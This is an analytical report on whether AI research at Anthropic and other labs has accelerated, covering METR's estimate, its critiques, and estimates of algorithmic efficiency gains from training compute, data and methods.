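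A small example shows why that assumption matters. Suppose a company's best model solves 50% of a benchmark's tasks one year, 80% the next and 90% the year after. To turn those percentages into capability, an analyst needs to know how much harder the last tasks are than the others. Under the logistic curve that the ECI uses, the odds of success go from 1 to 4 to 9. The first year's gain is ln 4, or 1.39, and the second year's is ln(9/4), or 0.81, so progress slowed by about 40%. If difficulty instead follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with many more tasks at the extremes, the same scores give gains of 1.38 and 1.70, so progress sped up by about 24%.

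The assumption matters most for models near a benchmark's ceiling, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. METR's own tests have the same problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models for METR later in November and concluded, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

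The estimate also depends on whose models the analysis includes. With models from all developers, METR got 1.4 instead of 1.9, and it offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been greater than its own figures indicate, in which case 1.9 would overstate the recent speed-up and 1.4 would be closer to the truth. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the trend in Anthropic's own models would be the better guide. Either way, 1.4 is below the interval around 1.9, so the choice of companies affects this estimate more than the statistical error in the scores does.

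### Models the public has not seen

Shortly before METR's assessment, Anthropic published its own figure of 1.7 in the system card released with Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, according to METR, the figures differ because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports when these models, identified by codename, finished training: Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

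Three extra models can matter this much because they come at the end of a short record. Suppose a company's models gained 15 points a year until October 2025 and 29 points a year afterwards, which is close to METR's ratio. After five months, its best model would be about 6 points above the old trend line (14 × 5/12). A single 6-point jump followed by a return to 15 points a year would put it in the same position, and nobody could tell the two histories apart. After twelve months, the steeper trend would put the best model 14 points above the old line, while the single jump would leave it 6 points above.

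Anthropic's later internal models make it hard to maintain that Claude Mythos, a line of models above the company's earlier Opus line, was a one-time jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The public record did look much like a single jump, and according to thezvi, someone who considers only public models can argue that it was one. The internal models don't rule out a jump combined with a faster pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used Claude to redraw METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fits the data quite well. The factor is 1.69 if the steeper slope starts ten weeks after the model became available inside the company, which gives researchers time to make use of it. dprkay's current hypothesis is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2 times.

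The mix of model sizes also complicates the trend. dprkay gets a slope of 34.8 points a year for the models other than Mythos, against 27 to 29 for Mythos. At those rates the two lines would soon cross, so at least one slope has to change. The smaller models may be catching up because Anthropic can now distil them from Mythos. In that case, their steep slope partly reflects an advance already made in Mythos, and an analyst who mixes the families will count some of the same progress twice.

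Unreleased models also need a date, and METR used the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees. Release dates can give a different slope if the delay between internal use and release changes. If two models became available internally six months apart and the later one scores 12 points higher, the company is gaining 24 points a year. If it released the earlier model immediately and the later one after two months, release dates would give a gain of 12 points in eight months, or 18 a year. The internal date is the right one for measuring how fast a company's research is moving, and the release date is right for tracking what customers can do. It would be unfair to compare Anthropic's unreleased models with released models from OpenAI or Google, because those companies also have better models in-house.

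### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR, which saw Anthropic's compute figures for many areas of training, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, though that would have been the simplest explanation. Anthropic used more compute in 2026 than in 2025, but the old trend already included steady growth in compute, so compute could have made the trend steeper only by growing faster than before.

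If the AECI rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, the growth rates of training compute and efficiency add together. Suppose the old pace was 1 and each contributed 0.5. If compute still contributes 0.5, efficiency has to contribute 1.4 to reach a total of 1.9. Progress in methods and data would then have sped up 2.8-fold, compared with 1.9-fold for the total. Anthropic deleted the real shares, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation with the actual numbers. dprkay also suggests that METR's finding may concern only the growth rate. A single model that used an unusually large amount of compute could still have produced the jump at Mythos.

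METR guesses that, excluding compute, AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, while other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of Anthropic's total progress. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, for example, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI's help, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace, and AI's help multiplies that pace by 1.67.

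AI mostly helps by assisting human researchers. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that setting up a single idea used to take a day or two, so colleagues left some experiments undone, and that with AI they test many more. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described early signs of such contributions.

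Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji, they put the average gain from the company's most capable internal model at about 12-fold in October, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort, and because speeding up individual researchers does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

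That last point can be put in numbers. Suppose a share s of the time between an idea and a better model is work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the rest, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before. The overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − s) + s/12).

To double the pace, s has to be about 55%. With s at 30%, the overall gain is 1.4, and at 80% it is 3.75. So the staff's answers are compatible with METR's estimate of two, but also with many other figures. With s at 55%, even if AI made the same work infinitely fast, the overall factor would rise only to 2.2.

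People may also misjudge their own speed. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed or forbidden at random. Afterwards they believed that the tools had cut their working time by 20%, but the tools had lengthened it by 19%. AI is far better now, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the programmers' mistake is still a reason to distrust self-reports. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey offered little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

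METR lists reasons it might be wrong in either direction. The acceleration could be larger than it thinks, because some growth rates appear to have risen again recently, AI may soon automate more research tasks, and the AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than real-world impact. The acceleration could be smaller if METR has underweighted causes other than AI. The AECI also mostly covers tasks with checkable answers, so progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to a normal pace look like an acceleration.

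Hiring is the most obvious alternative explanation for the speed-up. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned it, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favored an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic deleted that explanation. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, argues that a hiring spree, a store of new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. For hiring, this argument works only if there was a single spree, because a company whose research staff grows faster every year could keep up a faster pace for as long as the hiring continues.

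### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of capability progress. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a doubling. Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said an overall factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of July 15 may plausibly have crossed the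 threshold already, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic first told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, then said in a November 10 filing that it had met it. The company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is heading. McCandlish had also promised a separate report, due in the weeks after METR's, with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace.

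METR's split between AI and other causes matters for such a threshold. If the total pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then AI has multiplied the pace by 1.67. The threshold would then be met if it applies to the total pace, but not if it applies only to AI's contribution.

### One speed-up per company

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts that began in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist accepts the benchmark trend but disputes its cause. Of the objections to METR's result, this one does the most to change what the result means.

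When nostalgebraist draws a separate frontier for each company, the ECI's 2024 break turns out to come from OpenAI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast, overtook the others and led for some time, so the industry's trend nearly matched OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no speed-up in 2024. Their break came in late 2025 and is visible in the ordinary ECI, without the AECI or any unreleased models. As far as the sparse data show, it had the same shape as OpenAI's, with the slope suddenly doubling between two roughly straight lines. Anthropic was improving slightly faster than OpenAI before their respective breaks and also after them, which is how it caught up.

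Observers credited the first break to reasoning models and credit the second to AI coding agents. Nobody proposed that agents had caused the first, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. But nostalgebraist argues that if agents had brought a second doubling on top of the first, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company has doubled its pace once, at a different time. The simpler conclusion would be that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning sped up both companies, but Anthropic later.

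In an example with two companies, Company A starts at 100 points and gains 8 a year, then 16 a year from year 2. Company B starts at 95 and gains 10 a year, then 20 a year from year 3.

| Year | Company A | Company B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| 2 | 116 | 115 | 116 |
| 3 | 132 | 125 | 132 |
| 4.75 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| 6 | 180 | 185 | 185 |

When B speeds up in year 3, it is 7 points behind A. It then gains 4 points a year on A, so it draws level after 1.75 years. Until then, its doubled pace has no effect on the frontier. The frontier rises by 8 points a year until year 2, by 16 until year 4.75, and by 20 after that. B's doubling therefore appears in the frontier almost two years late, as an increase of a quarter. The frontier alone would show a large break in year 2 and a small one in year 4.75. Someone who saw only B would find a doubling in year 3 and might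 look for a cause in that year, although A had doubled its pace a year earlier.

Averaging the two companies' gains gives another acceleration factor. In the year before B's break, A gains 16 points and B gains 10, an average of 13. In the year after, they gain 16 and 20, an average of 18. The factor is 1.38, although B's own is 2. When METR included all developers, its figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4. The close match between 1.38 and 1.4 is a coincidence, but one would expect a fall of this kind in a pooled trend if the other companies had already sped up before October 2025. That would be a third reading of the gap, besides the two METR gave.

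Combining companies has a similar effect on revenue trends. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the total grew faster, even without a change in either company's growth rate. This kind of speed-up is gradual in a sum, whereas a frontier speeds up all at once when the faster company takes the lead.

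### What the frontier shows

Published ECI scores support the claim that the field has not doubled its pace a second time. In Epoch AI's data, Google's Gemini 3 Pro set a record of 153.1 points in November 2025. Four OpenAI models then raised the record in turn, ending with GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 in April 2026. Anthropic took the lead only in June, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. The frontier had risen by 9.4 points in 203 days, or about 17 points a year. That is close to the 15.5 points a year that followed the 2024 break, whereas a second doubling would have meant about 31. Even if Gemini 3 Pro's true score is at the bottom of its confidence interval and Fable 5's is at the top, the pace is only 26 points a year.

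This doesn't count against METR's estimate. Anthropic was behind for most of that period, so its acceleration could not have shown up in the frontier, just as B's could not before year 4.75. The period after Anthropic takes the lead is a stronger test, because the frontier's slope should move towards Anthropic's if it stays in front at twice its old pace. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took back the overall lead by September 2026, so that test has barely begun among public models.

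The delay between the two companies is harder to establish. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, scored 142.3 in an earlier version of Epoch AI's data. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, got the same score. Sonnet 4 was not Anthropic's largest model, and both confidence intervals are about 4 or 5 points wide, so the companies may have been between a few weeks and most of a year apart. But the breaks in their trends are a year or more apart. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, only five months after OpenAI's o1-preview and well before Anthropic's trend turned upwards.

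That timing fits poorly with the simplest form of the argument, in which adopting reasoning training is enough to double a company's pace. Nostalgebraist's version is about large-scale training, and Anthropic may have started with little reasoning training and expanded it only later in 2025. This explanation is plausible, but the public scores can't confirm it because they show only when the models improved, not what Anthropic changed in its training.

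### Answers to the late-arrival argument

METR already accepts part of nostalgebraist's explanation. It thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when nostalgebraist places the delayed advance, and it lists an unusually slow earlier period as a reason its estimate may be too high. The dispute is mainly about what has kept the pace high since then.

Rodriguez's point about duration does not settle the question, because a year-long speed-up like Anthropic's fits both explanations. The 2024 break suggests that a one-time advance can raise the pace for more than a year. The frontier kept to its new pace for two years after that break, and for much of that time AI agents were too weak to explain it. A new training method can have such a lasting effect because a company can keep applying it to more tasks with more computing power.

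METR's finding on compute is some evidence against Anthropic having expanded its reasoning training by increasing its total training compute at an accelerating rate. But the company could have moved compute from other kinds of training to reinforcement learning without changing how fast the total grew. Such a shift can't continue indefinitely, and dprkay believes that reinforcement learning's share is already so high that it may be impossible to double again. If the shift caused the speed-up, Anthropic's pace should soon fall back unless something else sustains it, whereas if AI assistance is the cause, the pace should hold or increase as the assistants improve.

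OpenAI provides a second test, because its models are about as good as Anthropic's and its researchers use them heavily. If AI assistance now nearly doubles the pace of research, OpenAI should be speeding up a second time. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, makes this argument using data that OpenAI published in November. OpenAI's researchers had increased their use of coding tools about tenfold since July, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled out. Grendel1209 concludes that METR's finding deserves less confidence. This evidence is indirect, because researchers could make faster progress by choosing better experiments without running more of them.

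METR then used OpenAI's own data to analyze how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The analysis, published on November 24, found an acceleration beginning around March 2026. This appears to be the second speed-up that nostalgebraist's argument doesn't allow for, but *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model codenamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After that, OpenAI could make several quick gains with computing power it already had. On this account, human researchers worked at a normal pace and their results arrived together.

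gw does not insist that this is true, only that it is the explanation to beat and that METR should have discussed it. The same standard applies to Anthropic. Nostalgebraist has shown that the benchmark trend alone gives no reason to prefer AI assistance to a delayed advance in training. METR's reason for preferring it lies in the interviews, which are hard to interpret, and in the deleted evidence. Its estimate that Anthropic has sped up has much better support than its estimate of AI's share.

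### Evidence from daily work at other companies

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, considers internal data from Google and OpenAI a better guide than benchmarks because they record AI's daily work, where tasks are messier and the ones models complete are much shorter. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has not published equally detailed figures. Outsiders are therefore least able to compare benchmark gains with ordinary work at the company with the largest reported acceleration.

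However, AI could be helping a company's researchers even if the company's progress is steady, because research may get harder as AI makes them more productive. If each unit of effort yields a third fewer advances than before, and AI raises the effective effort by half, the pace stays the same (2/3 × 3/2 = 1). An index would show no acceleration, even though the company would have slowed by a third without AI.

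## Training efficiency: dividing gains between compute and better methods

A capability index measures how much models have improved, but not how much of the improvement came from extra training compute and how much from algorithmic progress. To separate the two, researchers fix a level of capability and track how the training compute needed to reach it changes from year to year.

In an early study of image recognition, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt popular open-source classifiers and measured how much compute they needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The compute needed fell 44-fold over the seven years to 2019, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). That is about 1.7-fold a year, or a halving every 15 months.

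Effective compute combines gains in training efficiency and growth in training compute into one number. Suppose reaching some level of capability took 10^24 operations in 2024 and takes 2 × 10^23 in 2025, so methods have become five times as efficient. If the leading developer also raises its training compute fivefold, from 10^24 to 5 × 10^24 operations, its effective compute grows 25-fold. Its new model should be about as good as one trained with 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 2024 methods.

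### From threefold to sixfold a year

Retraining every important language model would cost too much, so most later studies work from results that developers have already published. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well they predicted standard collections of text. It started from a known scaling law for the prediction error L:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

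N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that no model can remove. The researchers then assume that each parameter and each piece of text counts for more every year, at a constant exponential rate. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so adding the two rates gives the rate at which the compute needed falls. For example, if better methods halved the parameters needed every 24 months and the text needed every 12 months, they would halve the compute needed every 8 months.

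The fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, which later writers usually round to three. Epoch AI has since used updated data to publish a much wider interval, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The fitted model also assumed that every laboratory had equally good software, and it covers only pretraining.

In the Rosetta Stone paper, which introduced the method behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues used their capability scale instead of text prediction. They assumed that a model's capability C rises with the logarithm of its training compute F:

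C = k·ln F + b.

Here k is the return on extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, the researchers used three families of Llama models from Meta, because models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. Their average k was 0.168. With k fixed, the researchers calculated b for every other model and found that b rose by 0.297 units a year among frontier models. A developer that kept its old methods would need about six times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)) to match one year's rise.

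The frontier as a whole rose by 0.55 units a year, so better methods and data supplied slightly more than half of the gain. The other 0.25 units would require training compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives about fivefold for the most compute-intensive models, which is consistent with this split. Other values of k would fit almost as well. Llama 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and a fourfold efficiency gain, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and a twentyfold gain. A lower k means that extra compute adds less capability, so methods must have contributed more of the same total gain.

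Other ways of estimating k change the result just as much. When Ho and colleagues fitted k to all models with known compute, the estimated efficiency gain at the capability frontier fell to 2.7-fold a year. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so this fit attributes to compute some of the gains from better methods. A regression that included the release date gave an estimate of twentyfold a year.

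Epoch AI's best guess, from its survey of such estimates, is tenfold a year including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The table combines several rates with fivefold growth in training compute. Because the two factors multiply, each one's share of the total gain is calculated with logarithms.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share due to training compute |
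|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 70% |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 59% |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 47% |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 41% |
| 50-fold | 250-fold | 29% |

Some figures agree better than this range suggests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three of them. Epoch AI's figure for training compute is a halving time of 8 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guesses about a fourfold gain a year, which is a halving time of 6 months. The third figure, 7½ months, comes from the falling price of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Running a model can get cheaper without any change in the cost of training it, so the third figure is weak support for the first.

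### Catching up with a known capability

An analysis from December 2025 found much faster rates by applying the fixed-level method to models from 2023 to 2025. The author set thresholds on an index of ten benchmarks, identified every model that reached each threshold with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through the models for each threshold. Training compute fell 16-fold a year on the median line and almost 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. Epoch AI reports that the author's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

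At one threshold, the line fell about 30,000-fold a year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with much less compute. Ho and colleagues warn of a similar case. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold fall every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, a year. OpenAI probably didn't make a fivefold discovery in that month. The two companies had methods of different quality, and that difference appears in the line as a change over time.

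These lines measure catch-up, which is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that somebody has already reached. Progress at the frontier is instead how much further the leading developer can get with a given amount of compute because its methods have improved. Suppose a leader spends 10^26 operations to reach 150 points, and a year later a follower gets there with 10^25, a tenfold catch-up. If the follower found better methods, the leader can adopt them, and its next 10^26 operations will take it well beyond 150. If the follower instead distilled the leader's model, the frontier stays where it was because there are no new methods for the leader to adopt.

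In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15% (adjusted for guessing) fell 50-fold. When they included small developers, it fell almost 8,000-fold.

Nearly all of the improvement at the frontier came from compute. The best score rose from 30.2%, for Llama 2 70B, to 84.6%, for GPT-4.5, while the training compute of the best model grew about 5,000-fold. The rise in score is a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute added 2.9, methods shared across the field added 0.7, and the difference between Meta's and OpenAI's own methods added 0.3. These were partly offset by a loss of 1.3, because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently, relative to what was typical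 for its company, than Llama 2 70B did.

Mertens and colleagues express the shared progress as a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency between their first period, which ended in September 2023, and their last, which began in July 2024. This is roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the older estimates. But their regression puts the whole gain before mid-2024, so the yearly rate does not look steady. They left out reasoning models because they had no data on how much compute those models use when answering. If developers put their best new methods into reasoning models, this could explain the lack of later gains.

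A government that regulates AI by training compute needs to know the catch-up rate, which is how fast the compute required for a given capability falls. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year and argues that any compute threshold for dangerous models would have to keep falling. At 3-fold a year, a capability that requires 10^26 operations today will require 10^25 in about two years. At 60-fold, the same drop will take less than seven months.

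### What distorts the figures

As with DistilBERT, distillation makes catching up appear to take little compute if the teacher's training compute is left out. Leaving it out is reasonable when estimating how soon other groups will have a capability, since the teacher already exists, but it is an error when predicting progress at the frontier. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded distilled models from their main estimate. Including them changed the estimate only from sixfold to fivefold, but developers often don't disclose distillation, so some distilled models probably remained in the main data.

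Training aimed at benchmarks also makes newer models look more efficient than they are. To look for this effect, Ho and colleagues estimated every model's capability twice, once from recent benchmarks that leading developers report in their announcements and once from recent ones that they don't. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap is small next to a year's progress, but with a k of 0.168 it looks like a doubling of efficiency. If it had all built up within one year, the sixfold estimate for that year would drop to about threefold. The 2024 study is less exposed to both problems because it measured text prediction and its data end in 2023.

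Leading companies rarely publish how much compute they use, so many of their models drop out of the analysis, which can bias estimates of progress in either direction. If the first model to reach a threshold used little compute and is missing, the trend starts from a less efficient model and progress looks too fast. Progress looks too slow if the missing model is a recent, efficient one. Mertens and colleagues filled some of these gaps with a website's estimates of model and data sizes. They found the same general pattern without those estimates, but that analysis left out large proprietary models.

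Reasoning models also make efficiency gains harder to measure. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models performed as well as ordinary models trained with about ten times as much compute. This is partly because reasoning models use more compute for each answer. Counting only training compute therefore makes the whole difference look like a gain in efficiency.

### Dividing a joint gain

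Even with perfect data, an analyst would have to decide how to divide a gain that compute and methods produce together. Suppose more compute alone would add 4 points to a model's score, better methods alone would add 2, and both together would add 10. An analyst who counts methods first would credit them with 2 points, while one who counts them after compute would credit them with 6, because they raise the gain from 4 to 10.

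The Shapley value, a rule from the branch of game theory that studies cooperation, takes the average over every possible order.

| Order | Credit for compute | Credit for methods |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 4 | 6 |
| Methods first | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

The credits always add up to the full 10 points. The rule gives each factor half of the 4 points that neither could produce alone. This equal split is a convention about fairness, and no experiment could show that it should have been 3 to 1. In a study that Ho and colleagues summarise, Erdil and Besiroglu applied the rule to image recognition and attributed 25–70% of the gains to algorithms, 30–55% to compute and 10–30% to data.

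The Shapley rule can also divide credit among research groups. In the earlier example, where both of B's advances build on A's work, the losses from removing each group in turn summed to nine, although there were only seven advances. A adds 4 advances if it joins before B and 6 if it joins after, for an average of 5. B adds 2 if it joins after A and nothing if it joins before, for an average of 1. C always adds 1. The credits of 5, 1 and 1 add up to seven. If two groups make the same discovery independently, each gets half the credit for it.

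To calculate these credits, an analyst has to know what every combination of groups would have achieved. Three groups form seven combinations and ten form 1,023, but we can observe the result of only the one that includes every group. The analyst would have to reconstruct the other results from a dated record of who introduced each method, which later models used it, how much compute those models took and whose models they learned from. The analyst would also have to judge whether another group would soon have found the same method, because no record can show that.

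Mertens and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the differences in score between models, which is easier. Across all 809 models, a Shapley calculation assigns 32% of the variation to training compute and leaves 47% unexplained. Depending on which models they include, 14–34% goes to the developer and only 3–10% to shared progress. These shares do not divide up the field's progress, because a method that every group adopts at once may advance the field enormously but contribute little to them, since it creates no differences between models released at the same time.

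The study also compares developers' efficiency with that of small developers. DeepSeek's methods make its compute 2.3 times as effective as a small developer's, and Microsoft's methods make its compute about 60 times as effective. Training on synthetic data may help explain Microsoft's figure, since Epoch AI mentions the company's Phi models as an example of the practice. If another company's model wrote some of that data, some of the credit for Microsoft's efficiency belongs to that company. For OpenAI, the regression implies a factor of about 10, with a range of 1.4 to 79 within one standard error. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which all compete for the frontier, are too uncertain to distinguish from no advantage.

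### Better data or better recipes

"Algorithmic progress" includes improvements to both the training recipe (the model's design and training procedure) and the data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of it came from better data. In Epoch AI's summary of the argument, developers moved from raw web pages to filtered and often synthetic text, and they spend billions of dollars on data, while recipes changed much less. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At a tenfold gain each year, the newer model would be a million times as efficient, and the two designs don't look different enough to explain that. Millidge sees recent exceptions, including reinforcement learning and a new training procedure called Muon. But reinforcement learning also depended on earlier gains from data, because a model has to succeed occasionally before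 it can learn from rewards.

Experiments can separate the effects of recipes and data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one public recipe and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. At their largest scale, 10^19 operations, newer data increased efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes increased it 3.7-fold. Together they increased it about 15-fold over the six years (1.57-fold a year), much less than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains.

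The Shapley rule is meant for cases like this, where the split depends on the order in which the changes are added. If both separate gains start from the 2019 baseline, data account for 92% of the joint gain, measured in logarithms, when they are added first and 52% when they are added second. The average is 72%, which leaves 28% for recipes. Data account for more of the gain than recipes in either order, but only slightly more when they are added second.

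The result may not hold for frontier models. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, so careful filtering helps it more than it would help a large one. Patel and Han also point out that many changes to training recipes mattered because they kept very large runs from failing. A change that allows a run ten times as large is a major advance, but it saves no compute at small scale, so small-scale comparisons show no gain from it.

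### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual innovations behind the threefold yearly trend, which would amount to a 22,000-fold gain if it held from 2012 to 2023. They began with ablation experiments on a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In an ablation experiment, a researcher swaps one component of a model for an older version and measures how much more compute the model needs to reach the same error.

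Most components mattered little. A newer activation function, the step that transforms signals inside the network, improved efficiency by 17%, and a newer way of encoding word order improved it by 44%. Different schedules for the learning rate, which controls how strongly each training step changes the model, made less than 5% difference. The biggest single gain, 87%, came from changing where the model rescales its internal signals. All the tested changes since the LSTM, including the switch to the Transformer, together improved efficiency 7.9-fold, well below the product of the separate gains. The researchers then made generous allowances for better data and other changes they could not test, which brought the total to 76-fold and left a gap of about 290-fold between that total and the trend.

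Scale explains much of the gap. The researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and found that the Transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. The error above a fixed minimum is proportional to C^(−0.093) for the Transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is training compute. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own, grows as C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4. The advantage was 7.9-fold in the smallest comparison, about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017, and 352-fold when extrapolated to 2023.

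The second innovation whose value depends on scale was a better balance between model size and training data. A rule published in 2020 led developers to put too much of any extra compute into larger models. The 2022 Chinchilla study found that they should increase model size and data in equal proportion. By 2023, this correction had improved training efficiency by another factor of 3.7.

Together with 2.6-fold from everything else, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a log scale, the move to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total and the new balance for 16%. Epoch AI quotes a figure of more than 20,000-fold from the same study, but that figure comes from an earlier version and refers to a larger amount of compute. The trend's total is still 6.5 times the revised one, and better data could account for some of the difference.

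The total is uncertain because the largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even if the curves still matched the measured results at 10^16 operations. The two large innovations accounted for most of the gain in every variant the researchers tried. The evidence that a few changes produced most of the progress is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the total.

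This need not contradict the finding that most progress came from data. Patel and Han start with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their comparison leaves out the move to the Transformer, the largest item on Gundlach and colleagues' list. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data.

### What this means for counting innovations

The Transformer is one entry, dated 2017, on a list of insights such as the Median Group's, but its contribution to measured efficiency grows every year as long as developers keep raising their compute, even if nobody invents anything else. Inferring the number of innovations from the efficiency gain would therefore give far too many. If a typical innovation improves efficiency by 50%, a 3,360-fold gain corresponds to 20 innovations, but two changes supplied the equivalent of almost 18 of them.

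The rate also depends on which baseline the analyst compares new models with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. The series' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63% each year, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so its yearly progress against them is zero. A steady exponential trend against an old baseline therefore does not show that anyone is still finding new methods.

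Groups with less compute also gain less from the same published ideas. For a group that trains with 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better methods may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they expect from better hardware. The same methods brought companies at the frontier gains of thousands of times. This dependence on scale also makes credit hard to divide. Much of the Transformer's value appears only in combination with large amounts of compute, like the 4 extra points in the Shapley example, and the group that invents a design may not be the one that can afford to scale it up.

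Forecasts of what happens when AI automates AI research are very sensitive to these estimates. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of all simulations, but in 0% of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The rate of efficiency progress affects the result more than any other input, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

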